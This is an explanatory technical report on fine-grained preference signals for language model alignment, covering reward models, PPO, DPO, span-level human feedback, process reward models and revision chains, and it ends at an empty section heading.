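# Fine-grained preference signals for language models: human labels, minimal edits, attention and confidence

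## How preference training works and what segment signals add

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its initial training teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. That alone does not make its answers helpful or accurate, so developers then train it on judgments about its responses. Usually, an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). The two responses form a preference pair, and each mark applies to a whole response.

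A fine-grained preference signal judges part of a response rather than the whole. This report calls that part a segment, which may be a token, a clause, a sentence or a step of reasoning. The underlying problem is known as credit assignment, which means deciding how much each part of a response contributed to the verdict on the whole. The literature on it has grown fast. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 69 papers from January 2024 through July 2026.

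A model asked what Australia's capital is and why it was chosen might answer, "The capital of Australia is Sydney. It was chosen in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne." Only the first "Sydney" is wrong, and replacing it with "Canberra" would make both sentences true. An annotator who compares this answer with a correct one will rightly reject it, but the rejection also covers the correct date and reason.

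### From verdicts to rewards

Training needs numbers, and an annotator's choice between two responses is not yet a number. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response depends on the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

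Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 4 gives about 98%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability. Developers use this formula to train a reward model, a network that is often a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. They adjust its parameters so that its scores make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

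The reward model then guides the policy, the language model being trained. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In the set-up of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, the policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model returns one score, and the episode ends. A small penalty at each token discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) specifies that the score goes only to the last token, which in the Australia answer comes twelve words after the mistake.

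PPO therefore has to work backwards, and it does so with a second learned network, the value function, which estimates from each unfinished text how much reward is still to come. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of a token measures how much better or worse things went after that token than the value function had predicted. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, but in small steps. If $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximizes the average of

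$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, the clipping removes the incentive to push $\rho_t$ outside the band around 1.

PPO already performs some credit assignment. If the value function has learned that answers beginning "The capital of Australia is Sydney" end badly, its estimate drops at "Sydney" and that token receives the penalty. But the value function learns from scores for whole responses, so it may not have learned this. Some newer algorithms have no value function. One is group relative policy optimization, which Song (2026) describes among the foundational methods in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*. It compares each response's score with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points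 out that when every token in a response shares one advantage, the penalty for an error spreads over the whole response, and credit from other rewards can outweigh it.

### DPO as a sum over tokens

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal that PPO also pursues, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy that does this best has a known form:

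$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels out of the gap that the Bradley–Terry model uses. The remaining reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so developers can train the policy $\pi_\theta$ directly on the pairs.

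The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. For a chosen response $y^w$ and a rejected response $y^l$ the DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t})} \;-\; \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})} \right)$$

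where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Each token contributes one log-ratio, positive if the policy now gives that token a higher probability than the reference model does. It looks like a reward for the token. Yet the loss depends only on the two sums, and no label in the data refers to any single term. The gradient makes this plain: one common factor, large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly, multiplies the push on every token in both responses. If the Australia answer is the rejected one, training pushes down "1908" with the same weight as "Sydney".

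### Two splits, one prediction

Could the policy or the reward model still learn the right split from enough pairs? The table below uses invented numbers to compare the Sydney answer with the same answer corrected to Canberra. It shows two ways of dividing the Sydney answer's total reward among its tokens.

| Part of the response | Sydney answer, penalty on the city | Sydney answer, penalty on the date | Canberra answer, under both splits |
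|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sydney / Canberra | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| It was chosen in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1908 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | +2 |

Under either split the gap is 4, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators prefer the Canberra answer about 98% of the time. One split penalizes the mistake. The other rewards the mistake and penalizes a correct date. (The same "1908" can earn different rewards in the two answers because a token's reward may depend on the text before it.)

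It is tempting to think that a cleverly chosen third response would expose the wrong split. Take the short answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney." It contains no date, so the split with the penalty on the date seems to leave it at +1, against −3 for the other. But nothing prevents that split from also charging −4 to the end-of-text token when an answer stops there, and then both totals are −3 again. The general recipe is to attach a number $\Phi$, called a potential, to every unfinished text and to change each token's reward by the difference the token makes to it:

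$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far and $a_t$ the next token. Summed over a response, everything cancels except the potential at the start, which both responses share, and the potential at the end, which is zero. In the table $\Phi$ is 4 at every point between "Sydney" and "1908" in the Sydney answer, and zero elsewhere. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that all token rewards related in this way produce the same preferences.

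Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited comparisons of complete sequences cannot rule out shifts of this kind in the reward, but that comparisons of fragments can. Suppose annotators compare the unfinished texts "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If the penalty is on the city, the scores are −3 and +1, and Canberra should win 98% of the time. If it is on the date, both score +1 and each should win half the time. The theorem is an idealization, since it needs comparisons of every possible fragment, down to single steps, and annotators whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. It still shows that judgments about parts carry information that judgments about wholes lack.

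Anyone who wants token rewards without such judgments has to make assumptions about how they relate to the reward for the whole response. Song calls token-level training from labels on whole responses "ill-posed without additional approximations". *S2T-RLHF* (2026), for instance, divides a response's reward over its sentences by non-negative weights that add up to one. Applied to the Australia answer with its total of −2, any such weights give the true second sentence a penalty or, at best, zero. Adding up the rewards is also a choice. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, note that summing positive token rewards favours long responses, and they also try the average and softened versions of the maximum and minimum.

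DPO's log-ratios also rest on an assumption, but a more principled one. In an ideally trained policy, a token's log-ratio equals its own reward plus the change it makes to the best total the policy can still expect. That quantity is the same under both splits in the table, so it is well defined even though the split behind the preferences is unknown. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position, and computed every token's log-ratio. The altered words stood out, while the rest kept similar values. This is encouraging, but Rafailov and colleagues call the evidence qualitative, and errors planted in an otherwise unchanged text are among the easiest to find. *Se-DPO* (2026), which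 bases its token weights partly on these log-ratios, acknowledges that other token rewards are possible and uses these as a convention.

### Whether the right split matters

There is a serious argument that it doesn't matter which words are penalized. Shifting rewards by a potential never changes which policy is best, so a learner with unlimited data and perfect optimization would learn the same policy whether the penalty fell on "Sydney" or on "1908". *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) also proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible responses, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from judgments of each step, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". The paper attributes any gap observed in experiments to the algorithms used.

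However, the horizon is the number of steps, and if each token of a long answer is a step, a polynomial factor in the horizon can account for most of the data needed. According to Yang and colleagues, feedback that comes only at the end makes gradients noisier and requires more samples to reach the same result. The case for segment signals therefore rests mainly on the limited data and imperfect algorithms that developers work with. But most segment signals are not shifts by a potential. A method that multiplies some tokens' log-ratios by larger weights can change which policy is best, and if the weights fall on the wrong words, training may do harm that a single judgment of the whole response would have avoided.

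Segment size also matters. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) notes that the credit for single tokens changes when the same words are tokenized differently, but the credit for a complete reasoning step does not.

### Three sources of segment signals

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, a paper from Alibaba that has a language model score each sentence on several criteria, sort the existing sources into three groups:

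- **Human annotation.** People label each segment of a response.
- **Annotation by a language model.** To save on human labour, a stronger model writes preference pairs that differ by minimal edits (revisions that change only what is needed to improve a response), or points out good and bad segments.
- **Internal signals.** Developers read numbers from inside a model, such as attention weights, which measure how much one position in the text draws on another, or DPO's token log-ratios.

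Human labels add new information but cost money to collect. A language model's annotations also add some information, to the extent that the model's judgment is good. Internal signals are easy to obtain because the numbers already exist, but they are proxies for an annotator's judgment. Using them assumes that they track what an annotator would have marked.

Li and colleagues criticize some of these methods for relying on signals that "can introduce noise and lack interpretability". They write that signals meant to reflect the importance of segments often come from statistical features such as edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another) or confidence (the probability that a model assigns to a token). The four works they cite for this come from two of the three groups, with two using annotation by a language model and two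 using internal signals. One of the works on internal signals uses attention, which is neither edit distance nor confidence. The main benchmark comparison in *2D-DPO* includes only one of the four works, and it measures the trained models rather than the noise in the signals.

Still, these signals could be noisy. An editor who corrects "Sydney" to "Canberra" may also change "chosen" to "selected", and counting edits gives both changes the same weight. A model may assign a high probability to "Sydney", because many people make that mistake, and a lower one to "1908", which is correct. Such noise does not necessarily ruin training. *Se-DPO* describes the size of the log-ratio alone as a mix of signal and noise, but weighting tokens by it still improved on ordinary DPO in the paper's own tests.

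"Interpretable" can mean that a person can see where the signal falls, or that a person can see why it falls there. A high attention weight on "Sydney" shows the place but not the reason. An annotator's note, "wrong city, the capital is Canberra", gives both. A low correctness score on the first sentence gives a general reason, but narrows the place only to six words. Edit distance, as a bare count, shows neither. The word-by-word comparison that produces the count does show the exact place, with "Sydney" struck out and "Canberra" written in, so the only interpretability complaint against methods that keep this comparison is that they don't give the reason.

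## Human labels on sentences and reasoning steps

The most direct way to find which part of a response is at fault is to ask human annotators. Two projects published in 2023 collected enough of these labels for training. In one, annotators marked errors in written answers to questions, and in the other they judged each step of mathematical solutions.

### Marking errors in an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, introduced a method called Fine-Grained RLHF. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their dataset, QA-Feedback, consists of questions that need an answer of several sentences, together with Wikipedia passages that contain the relevant information. A small language model wrote one answer to each of about 3,350 questions, and fifteen crowdworkers who had passed a qualification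 test searched the answers for errors. They looked for three categories:

- **Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence.** The worker highlights the span of text at fault, keeping it as short as possible.
- **Incorrect or unverifiable facts.** The worker highlights the span and, for an incorrect fact, names the passage sentence that contradicts it.
- **Missing information.** This applies to the whole answer, and the worker points to the passage sentences that the answer should have used.

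The worker then rewrites the answer to correct everything marked.

The instructions define these categories more narrowly than their names suggest. A fact is unverifiable if the passages don't mention it, so a worker would have to mark the correct date in the Australia answer if the passages left it out. Background information is relevant only if a human-written reference answer also used it. The labels therefore measure how well an answer matches the passages and one person's idea of a good answer, which is close to truth and usefulness but not the same. A span can have only one category, and irrelevance takes priority over factual error. Of the spans workers marked, 76% were in the irrelevance group and 24% were factual errors. Workers judged 75% of the answers incomplete.

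### From spans to clauses and sentences

Two workers independently annotated 300 of the answers. Wu and colleagues report that the workers seldom chose exactly the same span boundaries. But when answers were divided into clauses, meaning any piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons, the workers agreed on whether a clause was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent for 83% of them. They agreed on whether a sentence had a factual error for 92% of sentences, and on whether an answer was complete 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore used clauses as the unit for the first category, sentences for the second and whole responses for the third. A clause or sentence counts as faulty if any marked span of the relevant category overlaps it.

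Suppose three annotators mark the error in "The capital of Australia is Sydney." One highlights "Sydney", another "is Sydney", and the third the whole sentence. They have all noticed the same mistake, but if every word had its own label, the first and third annotators would disagree about five of the six words. If they were instead asked whether the sentence contains a factual error, all three would say yes. Labeling whole sentences removes the disagreement about which words to mark, but the label no longer shows which word is wrong, and the five harmless words are labeled the same as "Sydney".

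Another weakness of the overlap rule is that one overly strict mark is enough to label a whole clause as an error. Wu and colleagues noticed that irrelevance spans shorter than five words mostly carried little information or came from very strict workers, so they dropped them before training. That filter makes sense for irrelevance, but for factual errors it would remove one-word mistakes such as "Sydney".

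Researchers who study translation errors had already encountered the boundary problem. In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018), a study of English-to-Croatian translation, annotators agreed on the kind of error but often disagreed about its extent, even though they were instructed to mark only the words at issue. One suggested reason is that annotators have different corrections in mind. Someone who would replace one word marks only that word, while someone who would rewrite the sentence marks all of it. Clearer instructions can't fully remove this kind of disagreement, and it has persisted. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 score of at most 0.51 for the overlap between human annotators' error spans, where 1 would be a perfect match.

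Labeling larger units doesn't always improve agreement. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, describes a sentence in which one annotator classified the word "furious" and the other the word "absolutely". They disagreed because each could give the sentence only one label, though both labels may have been right. Fine-Grained RLHF mostly avoids this problem by asking a yes-or-no question for each category, so two workers who notice different factual errors in a sentence still give it the same label. Workers can still disagree when one considers a claim irrelevant and another considers it false, because the rules require them to choose one category.

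The three agreement figures don't isolate the effect of segment size, because the category changes along with the unit. Raw agreement also tends to be higher in categories where one label dominates. If two people labelled answers at random and each called 75% of them incomplete, they would agree on 62.5%. The same calculation, using the error rates in the training labels, gives about 50% for clauses and 57% for sentences. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. A rough estimate of kappa is 0.66 for clauses, 0.82 for sentences and 0.60 for completeness. The sentence figure is probably a little too high, because the training counts leave out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance. After the correction, the labels for factual errors in sentences are still the most reliable, but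 the completeness labels drop below the clause labels.

### Three reward models, one reward

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each category. The relevance model gives each clause +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one, and the factuality model does the same for each sentence. The completeness model gives the whole response a score with no fixed range, which it learns from pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward for the token at position $t$ combines all three:

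$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ indexes the categories, and category $k$ divides the response into $L_k$ segments. $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score of segment $j$, and $w_k$ is the weight of the category. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ equals 1 when token $t$ is the last token of segment $j$ and 0 otherwise, so each segment receives its score at its last token. The final term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The main experiments used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

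Neither sentence of the Australia answer contains a comma or semicolon, so each consists of one clause. If the reward models judge correctly, and $c$ stands for the completeness score, the rewards (without the penalty) are:

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward at the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| It was chosen in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. | +0.3 | +0.5 | 0.3c | 0.8 + 0.3c |

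Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" raises the first reward from −0.2 to +0.8. It should also raise $c$, since the answer no longer lacks the name of the capital. The correct date keeps its credit in both versions. The sentence labels show whether to penalize the city or the date, which a single verdict on the whole response could not show. They also place the penalty at the full stop directly after "Sydney" instead of twelve words later, although PPO still relies on its value function to identify which word in the sentence caused it.

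With these weights, a true but irrelevant sentence of one clause receives −0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality, a net reward of 0.2. Padding therefore increases the total reward, at least until a sentence has two irrelevant clauses. In the experiments, raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the answers by almost a third but also made them less factual and less complete. Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches from the passages and its answers grew by about three quarters. Without the factuality model, it tended to answer directly, ignored the passages and invented more. Wu and colleagues present the adjustable weights as a way to suit different users, which they are, but the developer still has to decide how much each kind of error matters, even if annotators locate every error correctly.

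The signal is fairly easy to interpret because a developer can see which sentence lost reward and in which category. But the annotator's evidence, such as the passage sentence that names Canberra, doesn't reach the policy, because the reward model reduces it to a reward of −1.

### How well the reward models learned the labels

The policy learns only from the reward models' predictions. The table compares the accuracy of these predictions with the agreement between two workers and with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label in the training data.

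| Judgment | Unit | Two workers agree | Reward model accuracy | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | clause | 83% | 69.6% | 52% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable | sentence | 92% | 77.8% | 68% |
| Completeness | whole response | 85% | 70.9% (on pairs) | 50% (on pairs) |
| Overall preference | pair of responses | | 57.2% | 50% |

The reward model agrees with a worker about 14 percentage points less often than another worker does, on both clauses and sentences. At this stage more of the noise comes from the model than from disagreement between people. A model that never reported a factual error would be right about 68% of the time, so 77.8% is only about 10 points better.

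Wu and colleagues examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, all of which concerned background information rather than direct answers. The definitions make this expected, because whether background counts as relevant depends on a reference answer, and the relevance model receives only the question and the response. The factuality model does better where errors matter most, in direct answers to the question, such as "Sydney". These contained more than 80% of the factual errors that people marked, and the model caught more than 80% of those.

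The whole-response preference model reached only 57.2% accuracy, barely above chance, while the completeness model reached 70.9%. Wu and colleagues take this gap as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than any single aspect of it. That is plausible, but the two models also learned from different kinds of labels. In the completeness training data, a program rather than a worker ranked the sampled answers, by comparing the passage sentences they drew on with those behind the worker's rewrite. A model can presumably learn a fixed rule like this more easily than the varying tastes of fifteen people.

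### What training achieved

Wu and colleagues used no human labels on segments in their first experiment. They trained GPT-2 large to continue web text without becoming toxic, using rewards from Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier built from human ratings. One version gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the full text. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before the sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward. The sum of the sentence rewards differs from the single reward only by a constant. The sentence rewards amount to a shift by a potential, so both versions would have the same best policy under the same penalty for drift.

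The sentence rewards worked better in practice. Toxicity, measured as the worst of four samples and averaged over prompts, fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards and to 0.130 with the single reward. Sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps and kept the text more fluent. So for a learner with limited data, the timing of a reward can matter even when the total doesn't change. The comparison is imperfect because Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately and chose different drift penalties, 0.1 and 0.3. The responses were also at most 48 tokens long, and the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result.

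The question-answering experiment used the human marks. Wu and colleagues trained T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers, then continued with PPO, using either the three fine-grained reward models or the one preference model. Workers then checked the answers to 200 test questions. Fine-grained training led to fewer errors than preference training in both span categories. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it left the answers with more irrelevance and repetition than before PPO. Workers judged the fine-grained model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and the preference-trained model's in 9.5%, with ties in the rest.

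Workers rated the fine-grained policy's answer better overall in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5%, and tied in 45%. If this comparison used the same 200 questions, which is consistent with the percentages, the fine-grained policy had 61 wins and 49 losses. Two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The completeness result, 39 wins to 19, is much harder to explain by chance. The evidence that marking errors reduces them is therefore reasonably good, but the evidence that people prefer the answers overall is weak. Still, the fine-grained policy did at least as well on overall preference as a policy trained directly on overall preferences.

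However, the experiment changes two things at once. The fine-grained rewards arrive earlier, and they separate three kinds of error that the preference reward mixes together. Either change could explain the gain. The policies were also small by current standards. They used GPT-2 and T5, which date from around 2019, with fewer than a billion parameters each. Stronger models probably make fewer crude errors like repetition and more subtle errors, which annotators might agree about less.

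### Whether the labels cost the same

Wu and colleagues state that fine-grained feedback costs no more to collect than preferences. Workers spent about 6 minutes on each question under either method and earned $1.65 per question on average, so labelling the training questions cost about $4,700 with each method. But workers marked errors in only one answer per question, while the preference task had them read four answers and compare all six possible pairs, so error marking took four times as long per answer.

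The yields per question are closer than this suggests. Six minutes of error marking produced, on average, about five clause labels and two sentence labels that were usable for training, plus the completeness judgment and the rewrite. Six minutes of comparison produced about five pairs that weren't ties. The claim of equal cost is therefore fair if it is about what a fixed budget buys. But a developer who now collects one comparison per prompt might have to pay more to switch to error marking, because comparing two answers should take less time than comparing four. How much less is hard to say, since reading the question and the passages takes the same time either way.

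The 6 minutes included the rewrite, which the relevance and factuality models never used, so error marking alone would have been quicker. However, someone has to define suitable error categories for every new task and choose a unit for each, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge takes considerable manual effort. In the question-answering experiment, the extra computation accounted for only about 1% of training time.

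### Judging reasoning steps

In mathematics it is easier to choose the unit in advance. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model based on GPT-4 to write its solutions with one step on each line, so annotators never had to decide where an error began or ended. Annotators labelled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but did not advance the solution, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. Whether neutral labels were counted as positive or negative changed the final results by less than one percentage point.

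For most of the data, annotators stopped at the first negative step. Under this rule, the first sentence of the Australia answer would get a negative label and the second would get none, even though it is true. This wastes information when an answer consists of separate facts, but it makes more sense for a proof, where later steps often build on the mistake and it is unclear how to judge them. Lightman and colleagues argue that recording the location of the first mistake adds little work, because without a known final answer, annotators already have to look for that mistake to decide whether a solution is correct.

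The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators produced nearly 1.1 million labels, but Lightman and colleagues removed those from quality checks and unfinished work. To qualify for the main phase, an annotator had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. This entry requirement doesn't measure how often annotators agree with each other, so it can't be compared with the 83% and 92% from QA-Feedback.

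Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because the reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. Only 14% of the solutions in the dataset end in a correct answer, yet 73% of the labelled steps are correct. If annotators had labelled whole solutions instead, most of those correct steps would have been in solutions labelled "wrong".

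A reward model trained on step labels is called a process reward model. Lightman and colleagues' model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.60, and lowering one of them to 0.10 cuts the score to 0.06. They compared it with an outcome reward model, trained only on whether solutions reach the right final answer. For each of 500 test problems, the solution-writing model produced 1,860 attempts and each reward model picked one. According to the 2024 conference version of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the process reward model's choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome reward model's for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. The order was the same on more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where the three methods scored 72.9%, 63.8%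 and 61.3% respectively.

These two reward models are hard to compare because they learned from different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the process model had the hand-picked ones. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of supervision covered identical solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large process reward model to label the solutions. At every dataset size, step labels worked better than both final-answer checking and whole-solution verdicts from the same large model, which penalized solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is better evidence that marking where the errors are helps, although the labels only imitate human ones.

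Their explanation is that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning where an attempt failed is much more informative than learning that it failed. This may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that step labels and outcome labels led to similar accuracy on grade-school mathematics, where problems are easier. Lightman and colleagues, however, attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to the small number of step labels in the earlier one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* showed that step labels make a reward model better at choosing among solutions. It did not show that they make a better policy, because neither version of its experiment trained the solution-writing model on the rewards.

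Because human step labels are expensive, researchers have since turned to automatic ones. A common method has a model complete the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared human and automatic labels. A reward model trained on 264,000 samples from PRM800K scored 56.5 out of 100 at finding the first wrong step. With 860,000 automatically labelled samples, the score was 46.5 when a language model judged the steps and 40.1 when the labels came from repeated completions. But at choosing the best of eight solutions, the model trained on human labels came last, with 64.9% correct against 65.9% for repeated completions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the selection test, which checks only the final answer and so counts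 solutions as correct even if they reach it through a wrong step.

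## Human-marked spans turned into chains of revisions

The reward models trained on QA-Feedback captured that a sentence was wrong but not why the annotator marked it. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) uses the annotator's reason as an instruction for a rewrite. The original and the rewrite then form a preference pair, so no reward model is needed. Annotators mark the parts of a response that they like or dislike and tick reasons. The model that wrote the response then revises one disliked part at a time, and the policy learns to prefer each version to the one before it.

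### From a marked span to a preference pair

The responses answer questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers on AI. GPT-4.1 generated five demanding questions for each document, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated two answers to each question with the document in its prompt. In a pilot study, three annotators marked spans in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. CH-Wang and colleagues sorted these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. The reasons for disliking a span include factual mistakes, wrongly credited sources, wordiness, lack of depth and plain disagreement.

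Four new annotators then read the answers in pairs. They highlighted spans in both answers, ticked every reason that applied, and chose the better answer. Likes and dislikes could overlap, so an annotator could like a passage's content and dislike its style. By contrast, QA-Feedback allowed only one category per span. The dataset covers 277 answers, with 1,303 disliked spans, 145 liked spans and an average of 3.8 reasons per span. Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in total, an average of about 80 words, or several sentences, per span.

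Suppose an annotator dislikes two parts of the Australia answer: "Sydney", because it is factually wrong, and "as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne", because it lacks useful detail. The chain might look like this:

| Version | Text | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The capital of Australia is Sydney. It was chosen in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. | |
| 1 | The capital of Australia is Canberra. It was chosen in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. | corrects the city |
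| 2 | The capital of Australia is Canberra. It was chosen in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, which both wanted to be the capital. | adds detail |

The chain gives two preference pairs, with version 1 preferred to version 0 and version 2 to version 1. The first pair differs in only one word. The words before it have the same probabilities in both versions, so their terms in the DPO loss cancel. The words after it follow different texts, so their terms may not cancel exactly. Nobody has to assign a number to "Sydney", because the difference between the two versions already provides the signal.

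Chains of revisions also make missed mistakes less harmful. In QA-Feedback, a sentence that nobody marked counted as correct, so a missed mistake became a false label. In a chain, a missed mistake usually stays in both versions, so the pair contains little information about whether it is a mistake.

For each rewrite, the model receives the question, the document, the answer with its marked spans, and the ticked reasons. It writes out the whole answer at every step and may adjust the surrounding text for coherence, but is told to keep roughly the same length. Liked spans produce no pairs of their own. CH-Wang and colleagues say the revisions go from left to right, but the prompt they print follows the span numbers, which they say they randomized.

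They also compute the Levenshtein distance, the standard form of edit distance, between versions. In *2D-DPO*, Li and colleagues criticized edit distance, among other statistics, as noisy and hard to interpret. Here, they use it to detect malformed chains, such as those where one step changes several separate places, and the model then has to produce a new chain. The distance isn't used to set rewards or weight tokens. It also can't detect a bad revision, since replacing "Sydney" with "Melbourne" changes one place, just as replacing it with "Canberra" does.

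### The cost of marking

Annotators took 455 seconds to complete the full protocol for a pair of answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain A/B ranking, in which they only choose the better answer. In addition to the one preference pair that an A/B ranking yields, the full protocol yields a pair for each revision step. With an average of 4.7 steps for each of the two answers, that makes 10.4 pairs in all, at about 44 seconds per pair, less than a ninth of the time per pair for an A/B ranking.

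CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs, because some kinds of pair may be more useful for training than others. They also note that their method did not train on the A/B choice. Without that pair, the saving is slightly less than ninefold. In addition, all the steps in one chain come from one annotator's reading of one answer and share most of their text, so the policy probably learns less from five of them than from five unrelated comparisons.

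The 9% is surprisingly low, since annotators would have marked about ten spans and ticked about forty boxes in the extra 36 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that choosing between two long answers to a hard question already forces people to work out their reasons, so writing them down adds little. In support, they cite Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko's *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), in which people classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that justified their verdict.

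But in that study, highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of the four annotators and more than quadrupled it for the other. The reported rates work out to about 5 to 11 extra seconds per passage, compared with 3.5 seconds per span here, where people also had to tick reasons. Zaidan and colleagues expected the relative overhead to shrink for harder judgments like these. The timing method may also explain some of the difference, since CH-Wang and colleagues excluded unusually long sessions to remove breaks and may have removed some very thorough annotation too. Still, even if marking doubled the time, each pair would cost only about a fifth as much as an A/B pair.

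As with QA-Feedback, these figures don't include the work of designing the categories. The checklist suits answers based on documents, and CH-Wang and colleagues expect that tutoring, therapy or code would need a new one.

### Variety, oversight or noise

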